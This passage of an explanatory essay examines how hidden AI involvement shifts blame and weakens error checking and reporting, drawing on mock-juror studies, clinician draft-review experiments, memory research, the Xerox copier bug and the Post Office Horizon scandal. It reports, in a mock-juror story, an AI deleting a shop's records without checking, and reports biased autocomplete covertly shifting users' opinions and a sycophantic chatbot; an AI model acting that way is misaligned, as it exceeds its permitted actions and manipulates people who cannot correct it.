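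When an AI-written text contains an error, a detailed explanation might therefore help the named source more than a bare statement that AI was involved. A publisher could name the company that supplied the summariser and explain how the software changed the original. None of these studies tested such an explanation.

### Mock jurors and leaking blame

Courts cannot hold an AI liable, because it is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the blame people would give the AI if they could. In a preregistered experiment published that November, they asked 199 American adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to act as jurors.

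The researchers first taught participants a simplified version of legal fault. A party is at fault if it acted without reasonable care, if the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and if such harm was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four stories in which someone lost $100,000.

In one of the stories, the AI is hidden from the victim. An author emails an unpublished novel to a few friends for comments. One friend, an editor, uploads it to an AI system for feedback instead of reading it. The company behind the system trains its AI on uploads unless users opt out. Other users later get the AI to reproduce long passages from the novel and post them online, and the author's publisher cancels the book deal.

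Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the checks on both of their stories, 69 (36.3%) gave the AI some fault at least once. Counting each story separately, participants gave the AI some fault in 97 of 389 judgments, or about a quarter.

Participants were much more likely to blame the AI when it had contributed to the harm. They assigned it some of the blame in 39.6% of judgments about the novel, but in only 9.5% of those about a man who damaged his kidneys by fasting. In the fasting story, the AI had produced a safe diet plan with a warning to consult a doctor, and the advice to fast came from a friend.

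The researchers then told everyone that the AI could not bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again among the other three parties. Three participants had given identical first answers about the novel, so their second answers are easy to compare.

| | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer of P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
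| Second answer of P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer of P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

P167 moved the AI's entire 15% to the company. P099 divided it among the other three parties in proportion to their existing shares. Those shares add up to 85%, so the author's 10% becomes 10/85, or 11.8%. In the same way, the company's 40% becomes 47.1% and the editor's 35% becomes 41.2%. Rounded, these figures match P099's answer.

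P033 assigned the company 10 points less blame, even though the company ran the AI that had just dropped out, and assigned 10 points more to the editor and 15 more to the author. In a court that reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the author could recover up to $90,000 under P167's answer and up to $75,000 under P033's.

Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage: some of the AI's share goes to the victim or the user when it could have gone to the company. How common it is depends on what counts as a leak. If the company should take over all of the AI's fault, as in P167's answer, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments (73%), to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23, and both in 17. If proportional scaling like P099's does not count as a leak, the figure falls to 26 of 95 judgments (27%). That count excludes two judgments that had given the AI all of the fault,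 which left nothing to scale.

The 27% figure better indicates how often people change their view of the remaining parties. Someone who can no longer choose the AI but whose opinion of everyone else stays the same will give P099's answer. The 73% figure depends on the view that a company should answer for everything its AI does. Nguyen and colleagues present legal arguments for that view but do not fully endorse it.

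Even the 27% may include some ordinary changes of mind. All the participants went through the step that removed the AI, so no comparison group answered twice with the AI still available. But the survey reminded participants of their first answers, so probably few of the changes were due to poor memory.

In a final round, participants learned how the percentages of fault they assigned would translate into payments. Very few then changed them enough to alter who had to pay, so they do not seem to have adjusted fault much to reach a particular financial result.

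The experiment also gives some support for applying the path model to cases involving AI. In this model, people ask about cause, duty and ability to prevent harm. When a participant's answers to such questions ranked one party above another, the participant assigned that party at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons. Randomly shuffling the shares of fault would have produced about 58%.

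Removing the AI from the list was the closest any of these experiments came to hiding it, but the mock jurors still knew what the AI had done and could still blame the company. An author who never found out about the upload would have had no reason to think of the AI or the company. Without those two, the author's 10% and the editor's 35% in the table's first answer scale up to 22% and 78%. The editor would deserve a good part of that blame, unlike a journalist blamed for a headline that Google's AI rewrote.

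### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | Change in human responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Hohenstein and Jung | App with AI suggestions and app without | Partner's share 19.5 percentage points lower with AI, after a failed conversation |
| Longin and colleagues | Active and inactive AI warning | Driver 28 points lower on a 200-point scale with active AI, after a crash |
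| Nyilasy and colleagues | AI teammate and human teammate | Human about 7 to 14 points higher with AI, on a 100-point slider |
| Carro and Lagnado | AI story with a developer and without | User 13 points lower with a developer, on a 100-point scale |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The same jurors with the AI as an option and without | AI's share leaked to victim or user in 27% or 73% of judgments that had blamed it |

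Only the loan experiments found that people held the human more responsible when an AI was involved, and only they compared the AI with another person. That comparison may explain the result. If an AI takes a third of a team's blame, its human teammate gets less blame than they would alone, but more than if a human colleague had taken half. This explanation does not cover every experiment. In their review of earlier work, Carro and Lagnado describe the evidence as mixed, with people blaming automated vehicles more than human drivers but blaming a farming robot less than a human who made the same decision.

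The options people are given also affect whom they blame. Allo users could blame the AI because the questionnaire listed it, and mock jurors had to blame somebody else once the AI was removed. The BBC and Ipsos survey, in which respondents divided blame among the AI, its provider and the cited news outlet, may have the same weakness. People who see "AI" on a list may choose it even if they wouldn't have thought of it themselves.

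Whether people see the AI as a tool or as something with a mind appears to affect blame less than one might expect. Longin's participants called the AI a tool and still held it responsible. The loan experiments found no sign that beliefs about the AI's mind explained the shift of responsibility to humans. The mock jurors who thought their everyday AI systems were better at planning or more able to feel were hardly more inclined to blame the AI in the stories.

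People seem to care more about who made the harmful choice, as the two versions of Brown's request suggest. The mock jurors disagreed about this in a story where an AI deleted a shop's records to free up server space. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data "without checking with anyone first" and saw no separate fault in the company. Another gave it 35%, reasoning that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

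On this reasoning, readers who knew that an AI had worded a false headline would mostly blame the AI or its provider. The recipient of a suggested reply would probably blame the user, even after learning that an AI wrote it, because the user chose and sent it.

The outcome matters too, but its effect differed between experiments. Longin's participants gave the AI a great deal of credit for an avoided crash, whereas Allo users gave it almost none for a successful conversation. This is probably because a warning just before a near miss looks like the cause of the escape, while the suggested replies had no obvious part in the conversation's success. A good summary or translation is probably more like the suggested replies, since readers have no particular reason to wonder who produced it.

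### The missing comparison

None of these experiments varied disclosure itself, so, like the BBC and Ipsos survey, they can't show how much blame would move if people learned about an AI that had been hidden from them. Participants who read about an AI, or used one, always knew it was there. The comparison groups had no AI, an inactive one or a human colleague, or read a different version of the AI story. To measure the effect of disclosure, researchers would have to give everybody the same faulty text from the same AI and tell only some of them where it came from. Asking how much the AI was to blame would reveal that there was one, so participants could first say in their own words who was responsible, much as Eslami and colleagues questioned Facebook users before revealing the algorithm.

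A third group could learn about the AI only after assigning blame. This would resemble the Mangione case, in which some iPhone users may have blamed the BBC before they heard about Apple's summaries. If most of the blame stayed with the outlet, a later correction would not be enough to repair its reputation.

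## Who checks output that nobody knows came from AI?

An error in AI-written text does harm only if everyone who could have stopped it fails to. Usually those people are the sender, who may read the text before it goes out under their name, and the recipient. If neither knows that AI wrote it, each checks it only as carefully as they would check the work of a person they trust. Knowing helps less than one might hope, because people who supervise automation tend to stop looking for its mistakes, and reading a faulty draft can change what the reader remembers or believes.

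### Why people stop watching a machine

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on two failings in how people work with automated systems, which researchers had mostly studied separately. One is automation bias, which leads people to miss problems that the system did not flag and to follow its advice when it is wrong. The other is complacency, monitoring a system less closely than its error rate warrants.

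Parasuraman and Manzey traced both automation complacency and automation bias to attention. Complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. People pay the least attention to a system that is nearly always right, because it seems to need the least. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice or training does not eliminate it.

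Telling staff to read AI drafts carefully is unlikely to solve the problem, because organisations tend to buy drafting tools for people who are already overloaded. American doctors, for example, now answer large numbers of messages that patients send through clinic websites called patient portals. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the COVID-19 pandemic drove a 157% increase in these messages, and that the work often runs into the evening.

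The design researcher Donald Norman argued in *The "problem" of automation* (1990) that accidents came from poor feedback, not from too much automation. One of his cases was a Boeing 747 whose outer engine slowly lost power in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust and kept the aircraft steady, so the crew had little sign of trouble until the autopilot reached its limit. The aircraft then rolled and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. A human co-pilot making the same corrections would probably have told the crew that the plane kept pulling to one side.

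In a later essay, Norman summed up the argument by saying that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors learn over many uneventful hours that they don't need to watch it. Norman proposed designs that assume errors will happen and give operators constant feedback.

A person's draft often shows where the writer had difficulty, through a gap, a question mark or a clumsy sentence, and an editor can use these signs to decide where to look. Language model output contains very few such signs. A summary that gets an article wrong reads as smoothly as an accurate one, and a machine translation does not mark where an ambiguous phrase could have been translated differently.

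### A system missing from the manual

The pilots in Norman's example knew they had an autopilot, but the first crews to fly the Boeing 737 MAX did not know about its Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), conventional control software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people.

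Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that the flight manual and crew training "did not include information about MCAS", The Phnom Penh Post reported. Boeing had decided during development that pilots did not need the information. The committee also criticised MCAS for relying on a single sensor. On this aircraft, the sensor was miscalibrated by 21 degrees, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*.

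Pilots train for a runaway stabiliser, a fault in which part of the tail keeps moving without a command, and can stop it with a pair of cut-out switches. Those switches would also have stopped MCAS, but the committee noted that a false MCAS activation does not look like the fault in the checklist. MCAS stopped moving the stabiliser whenever the pilots countered it with their own controls, and started again about five seconds after they let go. There is no evidence that the crew consulted the checklist or used the switches. They were also dealing with several alerts and with calls from air traffic control. PBS NewsHour's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* (2019) listed design flaws and maintenance lapses alongside the inadequate training, so the omission from the manual was one cause among several.

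A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft a day earlier, switched off the stabiliser trim and landed, though they did not report the fault. People can therefore sometimes recover from a hidden system's error by treating the symptom. The first instructions to pilots after the crash still did not name MCAS, an omission covered in the US House Transportation Committee's final report, but Boeing named it to airlines within two weeks. Knowing about the system isn't always enough to prevent an accident. In March 2019, another faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

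The comparison with AI text is limited because the Lion Air crew could feel that something was wrong and had to work out why, while someone reading a false summary often has no such warning. Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024), in *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, divide catching an AI's mistakes into noticing and judging, and point out that an "undo" or "edit" button is useless to someone who hasn't noticed a mistake. Invented details raise little suspicion because models tend to invent things that would normally be true. Omissions are even harder to notice because the reader would have to find the missing fact in the original, which they may not have read because they had the summary.

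### Doctors who know that an AI wrote the draft

If a patient doesn't know that AI drafts the clinic's messages, only the doctor can check them knowing they came from AI. Joshua Biro and colleagues tested this check in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the design. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers then looked at whether the physicians removed the errors before "sending" the replies.

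Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, according to the summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Since more physicians missed the errors than sent the drafts unedited, some must have reworded a draft and left the mistake in it, so an edited draft is weak evidence that somebody checked its facts. All but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error, Medical Economics reported. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

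Twenty physicians is a small sample, and the patients were fictitious. A doctor who remembers the real patient might spot a wrong medicine more easily, but might also have less time to check because other patients are waiting.

Clinicians in real clinics seem much choosier. In the live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used 12% to 36% of the drafts, and in one pilot only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered a larger set of studies and also found low adoption in real-world pilots and a near-universal need for edits.

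These figures show that doctors don't send every draft the AI produces. They are much weaker evidence that doctors catch errors, because a doctor may reject one draft for its tone or irrelevance and then accept another that is friendly, relevant and wrong. The New York system also drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so many of the unused drafts were never needed. To measure how many errors get through, researchers would have to compare the messages doctors sent with the patients' records. In a simulated study of cancer patients' messages, included in the review by Hu and colleagues, about 7% of the AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

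Checking also takes the time that the drafts were supposed to save. In one of the live trials, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer messages. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reported a saving of about 20 seconds a message but cautioned that the effort of reviewing drafts might cancel it out. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, makes a similar point about time spent correcting mistakes. A hospital that judges its drafting tool by minutes saved unintentionally rewards the doctors who check least.

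### How a draft changes its checker

A person might not check the draft at all. Even someone who does may compare it with a memory that the draft has altered.

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that misleading information can distort what witnesses remember. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested whether AI summaries do this too, using two short animated clips of a red car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. The clips were almost identical, but one showed a stop sign and the other a yield (give way) sign.

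The researchers first asked two AI systems, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to summarize two video clips factually and neutrally in at least 300 words, and collected 20 summaries. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that every summary contained between 7 and 21 mistakes. Some added pedestrians or vehicles, and 19 of the 20 left out the collision. The test can't provide a general error rate for video summaries because it used only two clips, one prompt and two models, one of them a small, cheap model from 2025. It does show that a long, fluent summary can omit the only important event.

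In the memory experiment, people watched one of the clips and returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary and take a test with two options per question. Among the 328 adults analyzed, 83.6% of those whose summary matched the clip correctly identified the road sign, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong sign, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants had not simply forgotten the clip, since 96.6% of them remembered whether the scene took place by day or night.

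The researchers had edited the misleading summaries so that they named the wrong sign. SmarterArticles argues that this matters little because the models made the same kind of error by themselves, but that seems hasty. The models' most striking error was omitting the crash, which someone who had watched it would surely notice. A wrong road sign is a small, plausible substitution, which is probably the kind of error most likely to change a memory.

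The summary may also not have overwritten anything. Some participants may never have taken in the sign and simply accepted the summary's version. Either explanation has the same result for checking. A manager who approves AI minutes the day after a meeting will pass a wrong figure whether the minutes replaced a memory of the right one or filled a gap.

Police reports raise the same problem with higher stakes, because some American officers now file reports that software has drafted from body-camera audio. *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) tested 432 participants, who read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated report. Errors in the report could distort their memory and their view of the incident. The team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect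 Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), adds that actively reviewing the report gave partial protection. So an officer who actively reviews a draft is better protected from its errors than one who only reads it, but is still not a neutral judge of it.

Having the checker form a view before seeing the AI's helps only to a degree. In an experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it about a third of the time when the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed. Someone reviewing a draft letter usually has no earlier answer of their own to stick to.

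People with little knowledge of the subject are probably the most vulnerable to errors in AI output. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave AI explanations to some of 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. The misled students' confidence did not indicate whether they were right, so asking them which answers to recheck would not have worked.

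Drafts can change opinions as well as memories. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied autocomplete, which suggests how to finish a sentence as the user types. In two preregistered experiments, 2,582 people wrote about important social issues, some with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The attitudes those participants expressed afterwards had shifted toward the AI's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. The control group's attitudes did not shift. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that most people who saw the biased suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most completely rejected the idea that it had influenced them.

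In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others just after. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* quotes Williams-Ceci as surprised that neither measure reduced the shift in opinions, since both can work against ordinary misinformation. Mor Naaman, the senior author, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a flattering chatbot, though this doesn't settle whether labels make people check more.

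The sender of an AI-assisted message is supposed to read it over before sending it, to check that it says what they think. If the AI's suggestions have already changed what the sender thinks, the message will pass this check. The recipient may later hold the sender to a position that the sender would not have taken without the AI, and the sender will probably defend it.

### What recipients check

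Recipients are the last people who can check a text, and they usually know the least about how it was produced. Search summaries are a useful test because they tell recipients more about their origin than most AI intermediaries do. Google labels its AI Overviews as AI and places links to sources beside them. Pew Research Center examined the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. These adults clicked a link inside the AI summary on 1% of their visits to results pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

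The figures make it unlikely that readers routinely compare AI summaries with their sources. Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking, though, and the searches that triggered a summary may have been ones with easy answers that nobody needs to verify, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam also write in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* that users are now likely to stop reading at the AI text.

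Glassman's search shows what such readers can miss. She looked up how the chance of having fraternal twins changes with the mother's age. Google's AI answer gave rates of between 5% and 7% for women over 35 and cited the website BabyCenter. Another box further down the results page seemed to confirm these numbers, but it took them from the same BabyCenter page. When she opened that page, she found that the figures covered only women who had used assisted reproductive technology, in which doctors often transfer more than one embryo. Both answers had also left out the rate for women under 35, which was even higher.

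Every number in the AI's answer was on the BabyCenter page. The answer was misleading because of what it omitted, and nothing in the search results showed the omission. A reader who relied on the answer and later learned it was misleading might well have blamed BabyCenter, whose page had explained the figures correctly.

Summaries may also leave people less able to catch later errors. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes seven experiments in which more than 10,000 participants learned about assigned topics from chatbots or ordinary web searches. The chatbot users learned faster but could afterwards offer fewer of the concrete facts that people need to spot errors in later summaries.

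### An invented example

Suppose an organisation sends 1,000 AI-written messages and 50 contain an error. The sender can check each message, and then the recipient can. All the rates here are made up to show how the two checks combine.

Suppose that when the sender and recipient both know about the AI, the sender checks 80% of the messages and catches 60% of the errors in those, while the recipient checks 40% and catches 30%. When neither knows, the sender checks 40% and the recipient 10%, and each still catches the same share of errors in the messages they check. If the messages contain 50 errors, the number left when both know is 50 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.6) × (1 − 0.4 × 0.3), or about 23.

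| | Both know about the AI | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at the start | 50 | 50 |
| Caught by the sender | 24 | 12 |
| Left for the recipient | 26 | 38 |
| Caught by the recipient | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Surviving errors | 22.9 | 36.9 |

Hiding the AI lets about 14 more of the 50 errors through, mostly because the sender checks less. If only the sender checked less, 33 errors would get through, compared with 25 if only the recipient did, as when a doctor knows about the AI and the patient does not. In a case like Apple's notification summaries, the named source never sees the text, so the sender catches nothing and 48 or 49 errors get through.

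The evidence supports the assumption that recipients catch few errors. Pew's searchers rarely opened a source, which suggests that 40% is far too high a checking rate even for recipients who know about the AI. The sender's rates also look optimistic. Together they mean that a sender who knows about the AI stops 48% of the errors, but in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, about two thirds of the physicians or more missed each planted error. If a doctor who knows about the AI stops 30% of the errors and an unsuspecting patient checks 10% of the messages, 34 errors survive, nearly as many as when neither person knows.

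The most important assumption is that senders check half as often when they do not know about the AI, and it has the least direct support. None of these experiments hid the AI from some senders and revealed it to others. An editor would plausibly read a guest article more closely after learning that a chatbot wrote it. But the work on complacency suggests that this extra care would fade if the next hundred articles were fine, and an editor who trusts the software more than the guest might check less from the start.

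The calculation also treats the two checks as independent, assuming that the recipient is as likely to catch an error the sender missed as any other. In practice, the errors that reach the recipient will mostly be the convincing ones. Suppose that half of the 50 errors are crude and half are convincing. Suppose also that, of the errors they examine, the sender catches 90% of the crude ones and 30% of the convincing ones, while the recipient catches 55% and 5%. Their average catch rates are still 60% and 30%. When both people know about the AI, the recipient now catches about two errors instead of three, and nearly 19 of the 24 errors that remain are convincing.

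Adding more readers of the same kind would therefore help little, particularly if each assumes the others have checked. A second AI might flag some of the errors, but Glassman and colleagues point out that somebody then has to check its judgments too. The most useful checker knows something that the draft cannot change. For example, a patient allergic to penicillin may catch a prescription for it that her doctor overlooked in a well-written reply, whether or not she suspects an AI was involved.

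## Do the errors get reported and traced?

An error that both the sender and the recipient miss can still lead to a repair if somebody reports it later. A person first has to notice the error, realise that software caused it, find somewhere to report it and file the report. The report then has to reach someone who can change the system. Hiding the AI does most damage when people look for the cause, because nobody reports a program they don't know about. They may instead complain about a doctor they think was careless or a newspaper they think was dishonest.

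### From 37 errors to less than one report

In the invented example of 1,000 AI-written messages, 37 errors got past both checks when neither the sender nor the recipient knew about the AI, and 23 did when both knew. Suppose people eventually notice 30% of these errors and, when the AI is hidden, attribute 20% of the ones they notice to software. Suppose also that half of the people who suspect software find a channel for reporting the error, and half of those use it. When the AI is hidden, the expected number of reports is then 37 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.6. If people who know about the AI attribute 80% of the errors they notice to it, and the other rates stay the same, the expected number is 23 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1.4.

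| | Neither knows about the AI | Both know |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving errors | 37 | 23 |
| Noticed later | 11.1 | 6.9 |
| Put down to software | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Reporting channel found | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Reports filed | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The openly used AI makes fewer errors than the hidden one but is the subject of more than twice as many error reports. Anyone who compared the two systems by counting reports would conclude that the hidden one was safer.

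A better reporting form would bring in few reports of the hidden system's errors. Even if everybody who suspected software filled in the form, the provider would hear of about 2 errors out of 37, because people would attribute the other 9 they noticed to something else. One report is also rarely enough. A single wrong dose in a doctor's letter looks like a slip, and only several from different clinics would suggest a fault in the program that wrote the letters.

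The 20% figure is the least certain of these rates. It is probably too low for a garbled translation, which many people would recognise as a machine's work, and too high for a plausible wrong date in a letter with a doctor's signature.

### Copiers that changed the numbers

Software was altering documents long before language models. In July 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox office copier and found that some of the room sizes had changed. The copy listed one room at about 22 square metres and the much larger room next to it at 14. The copier used no AI, but it changed content between the author and the reader without either of them knowing.

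Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* explains the cause. To save space, the copier cut each page into small patches, grouped the ones that looked alike, and stored one patch to replace all the others in its group. When the software grouped a 6 with the 8s, a sharp 8 appeared on the copy. A smudged digit would have made readers suspicious, but these wrong digits looked normal.

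Kriesel was lucky to notice the errors. A reader can compare a room's stated size with the drawing, and a 65 that had become 85 stood out in a table of costs because the figures should have been in ascending order. Most invoices contain no such clues. Tracing the cause also took some skill. Kriesel had switched off text recognition, the obvious possible cause, and tested two models of copier, one of which produced different wrong numbers on each run. An office worker who found a wrong figure would more likely have blamed whoever typed it.

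Kriesel told Xerox the next day. The support staff he dealt with had never heard of the problem, though some managed to reproduce it. After a week without a solution, he published his findings, and from the following day people around the world wrote to say they could reproduce it too. On 6 August, a Xerox vice president told him that the company knew characters could change in the compression mode it called "normal". Kriesel learned that the 300-page manual contained two notices about this, but the warning had not reached the support staff.

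Xerox then assured customers that the factory settings were safe. By 9 August Kriesel had found wrong digits with those settings and a higher resolution than they required, and three days later Xerox confirmed an eight-year-old bug that could affect every compression mode. According to resellers' figures, there were hundreds of thousands of such copiers. With that many copiers over eight years, people probably saw wrong digits but took them for typing mistakes.

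Fear of embarrassment can also stop people from reporting errors. Companies that asked Kriesel for help with their own scans wanted no publicity, and large ones did not even want their employees to know.

### The Post Office and its branch managers

Xerox's customers could correct a wrong figure if they found it, but sub-postmasters, who managed British Post Office branches, could lose their savings or go to prison over one. From around 2000 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. When the cash in a branch fell short of Horizon's figure, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster liable, and it prosecuted many of them for offences such as theft.

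Faults in Horizon had caused many of the shortfalls. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, led by Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and that many thousands were wrongly held responsible for losses that were "illusory, as opposed to real". The Post Office relied throughout on the claim that Horizon's data was "wholly reliable".

These managers were better placed to report an error than most people who receive hidden AI output. They could hardly overlook a shortfall they had to repay, they knew which software they were using, and they could complain to the Post Office. But the Post Office was also accusing them, and its chair, Nigel Railton, admitted in its *We apologise unreservedly* that it "did not listen to postmasters".

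Each manager could see only one branch's accounts. The Post Office could compare thousands of branches, and a run of unexplained shortfalls should have raised doubts about the system they shared. Instead, it treated the shortfalls as evidence against individual managers. Someone blamed for a hidden AI's error would have even less information, because they would not know which system to question.

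The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists, among other topics, what executives at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew about Horizon's faults and when they knew it. In July 2026 the inquiry's website still announced only the first volume of the final report, which covers compensation and the human impact.

Errors become harder to trace as records disappear. Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used a program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks. In March 2026, Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the Post Office had at first held no information on Capture (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Campaigners had to piece together how it worked. When he spoke, the first Capture case was going to the Court of Appeal, where the Post Office was opposing it, and the woman concerned had died.

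### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales had made Horizon's figures difficult to challenge. Until 2000, a party could use a computer-produced document as evidence only after showing that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. In 1997, the Law Commission recommended repealing this rule, and since its repeal courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) paraphrased the presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

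In principle, a defendant only has to show that the software may have malfunctioned, and the other side must then prove that it worked, but the evidence of a malfunction is often inside a system that the other side controls. In an academic submission to the government, Probable Futures noted that the sub-postmasters had been unable to rebut the presumption and proposed moving the burden of proof to prosecutors and software developers. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, objected that computer scientists themselves do not presume that all software is reliable.

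The practical argument for keeping the presumption is that prosecutors use computer evidence in huge numbers of cases, including routine driving offences, and proving each time that the computer worked could overwhelm the courts. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) refer to the "potentially severe consequences" of such a requirement. Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, gave the Lords a reasonable answer. The minister had told him that France, Germany and India all demand more proof that digital evidence is reliable, and Arbuthnot said that their criminal processes "have not ground to a halt" (Hansard).

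The government asked for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. Almost a year later, according to Hansard, Lord Keen complained that ministers had had enough time to consider it. In the same debate Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption, but withdrew the proposal. Arbuthnot had understood from the minister that she preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. In May the rule committee approved draft changes on which ministers were to consult the peers who had spoken. None of these steps removed the presumption.

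Hidden AI could also fall outside a future reform. The government suggested covering evidence that software generates, including AI output, while excluding material that a device merely records, such as emails and text messages. An email written by an AI assistant would be hard to classify. It looks like a message from one person to another, and a court would probably treat it as one unless somebody knew about the assistant. Baroness Kidron asked the minister how people harmed by a computer error could make their case "without having proper access to the system". Making that case is even harder for people who do not know that a system was involved.

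### Hospital safety reports

Hospitals ask staff to report near misses as well as harm, so they should be good at catching such errors. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health service for veterans, receives about 180,000 safety reports a year. The VA's Office of Inspector General searched the reporting system for any mention of AI and found none (*Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, 2026).

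VA clinicians were using AI. The department gives them two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for work that may involve patients' information. Staff had shared 135 prompts for these tools through an internal app. The inspectors classed 79 of them as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising. The VA had no means of measuring how much staff used the tools for patient care.

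An absence of reports is therefore poor evidence that there were no errors. The inspectors cited Elham Asgari and colleagues, who found a hallucination rate of 1.5% in AI-written clinical notes and classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Those rates may not apply to the VA's tools, whose output depends heavily on what each user types in. But a large health service with similar rates would make some serious mistakes.

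The reporting form had no category for AI. A safety manager might file a wrong-drug case by what happened to the patient, without recording that a chat tool had drafted the note that led to the error. The AI lead at the VA's National Center for Patient Safety told the inspectors, "It's very tricky. We don't have the best answer yet." The center had asked in 2025 for AI to be added to the form's list of causes, but the military health agency that shares the system had not made a formal decision.

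The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that progress came after the inspectors sent a warning in January 2026. The center now plans to add an AI category, teach staff to recognise AI-related events, and consider AI when it investigates the causes of an incident. The VA aims to complete these and the other recommended changes by April 2027.

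The new category should help a doctor who used a chat tool and discovered its mistake too late. It will do much less for a nurse who finds a wrong allergy in a colleague's note, because the VA cannot identify which notes AI wrote. The nurse would have to ask the colleague, who may be reluctant to admit signing the note without checking it. Guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommends voluntary, blinded reporting. That may encourage the colleague to report the mistake, but only if they realise the AI introduced it.

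### Public lists of AI errors

Several organisations keep public lists of AI failures. Entries usually begin with a press report, so a hidden AI gets onto a list only after somebody has exposed it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), for example, has an entry on the news headlines that Google's AI rewrote in search results. An AI system used press coverage to write the entry's summary and explain why the case counted as an incident, meaning that harm had already occurred. The entry, *Google's AI-Generated Headlines in Search Results Spark Misinformation Concerns*, labels both passages as AI-generated. It depends on journalists at The Verge having recognised that the headlines on their stories were not theirs. It treats Google's whole test as one incident, however many headlines were replaced, so the number of entries in such a database is a poor guide to the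 number of errors.

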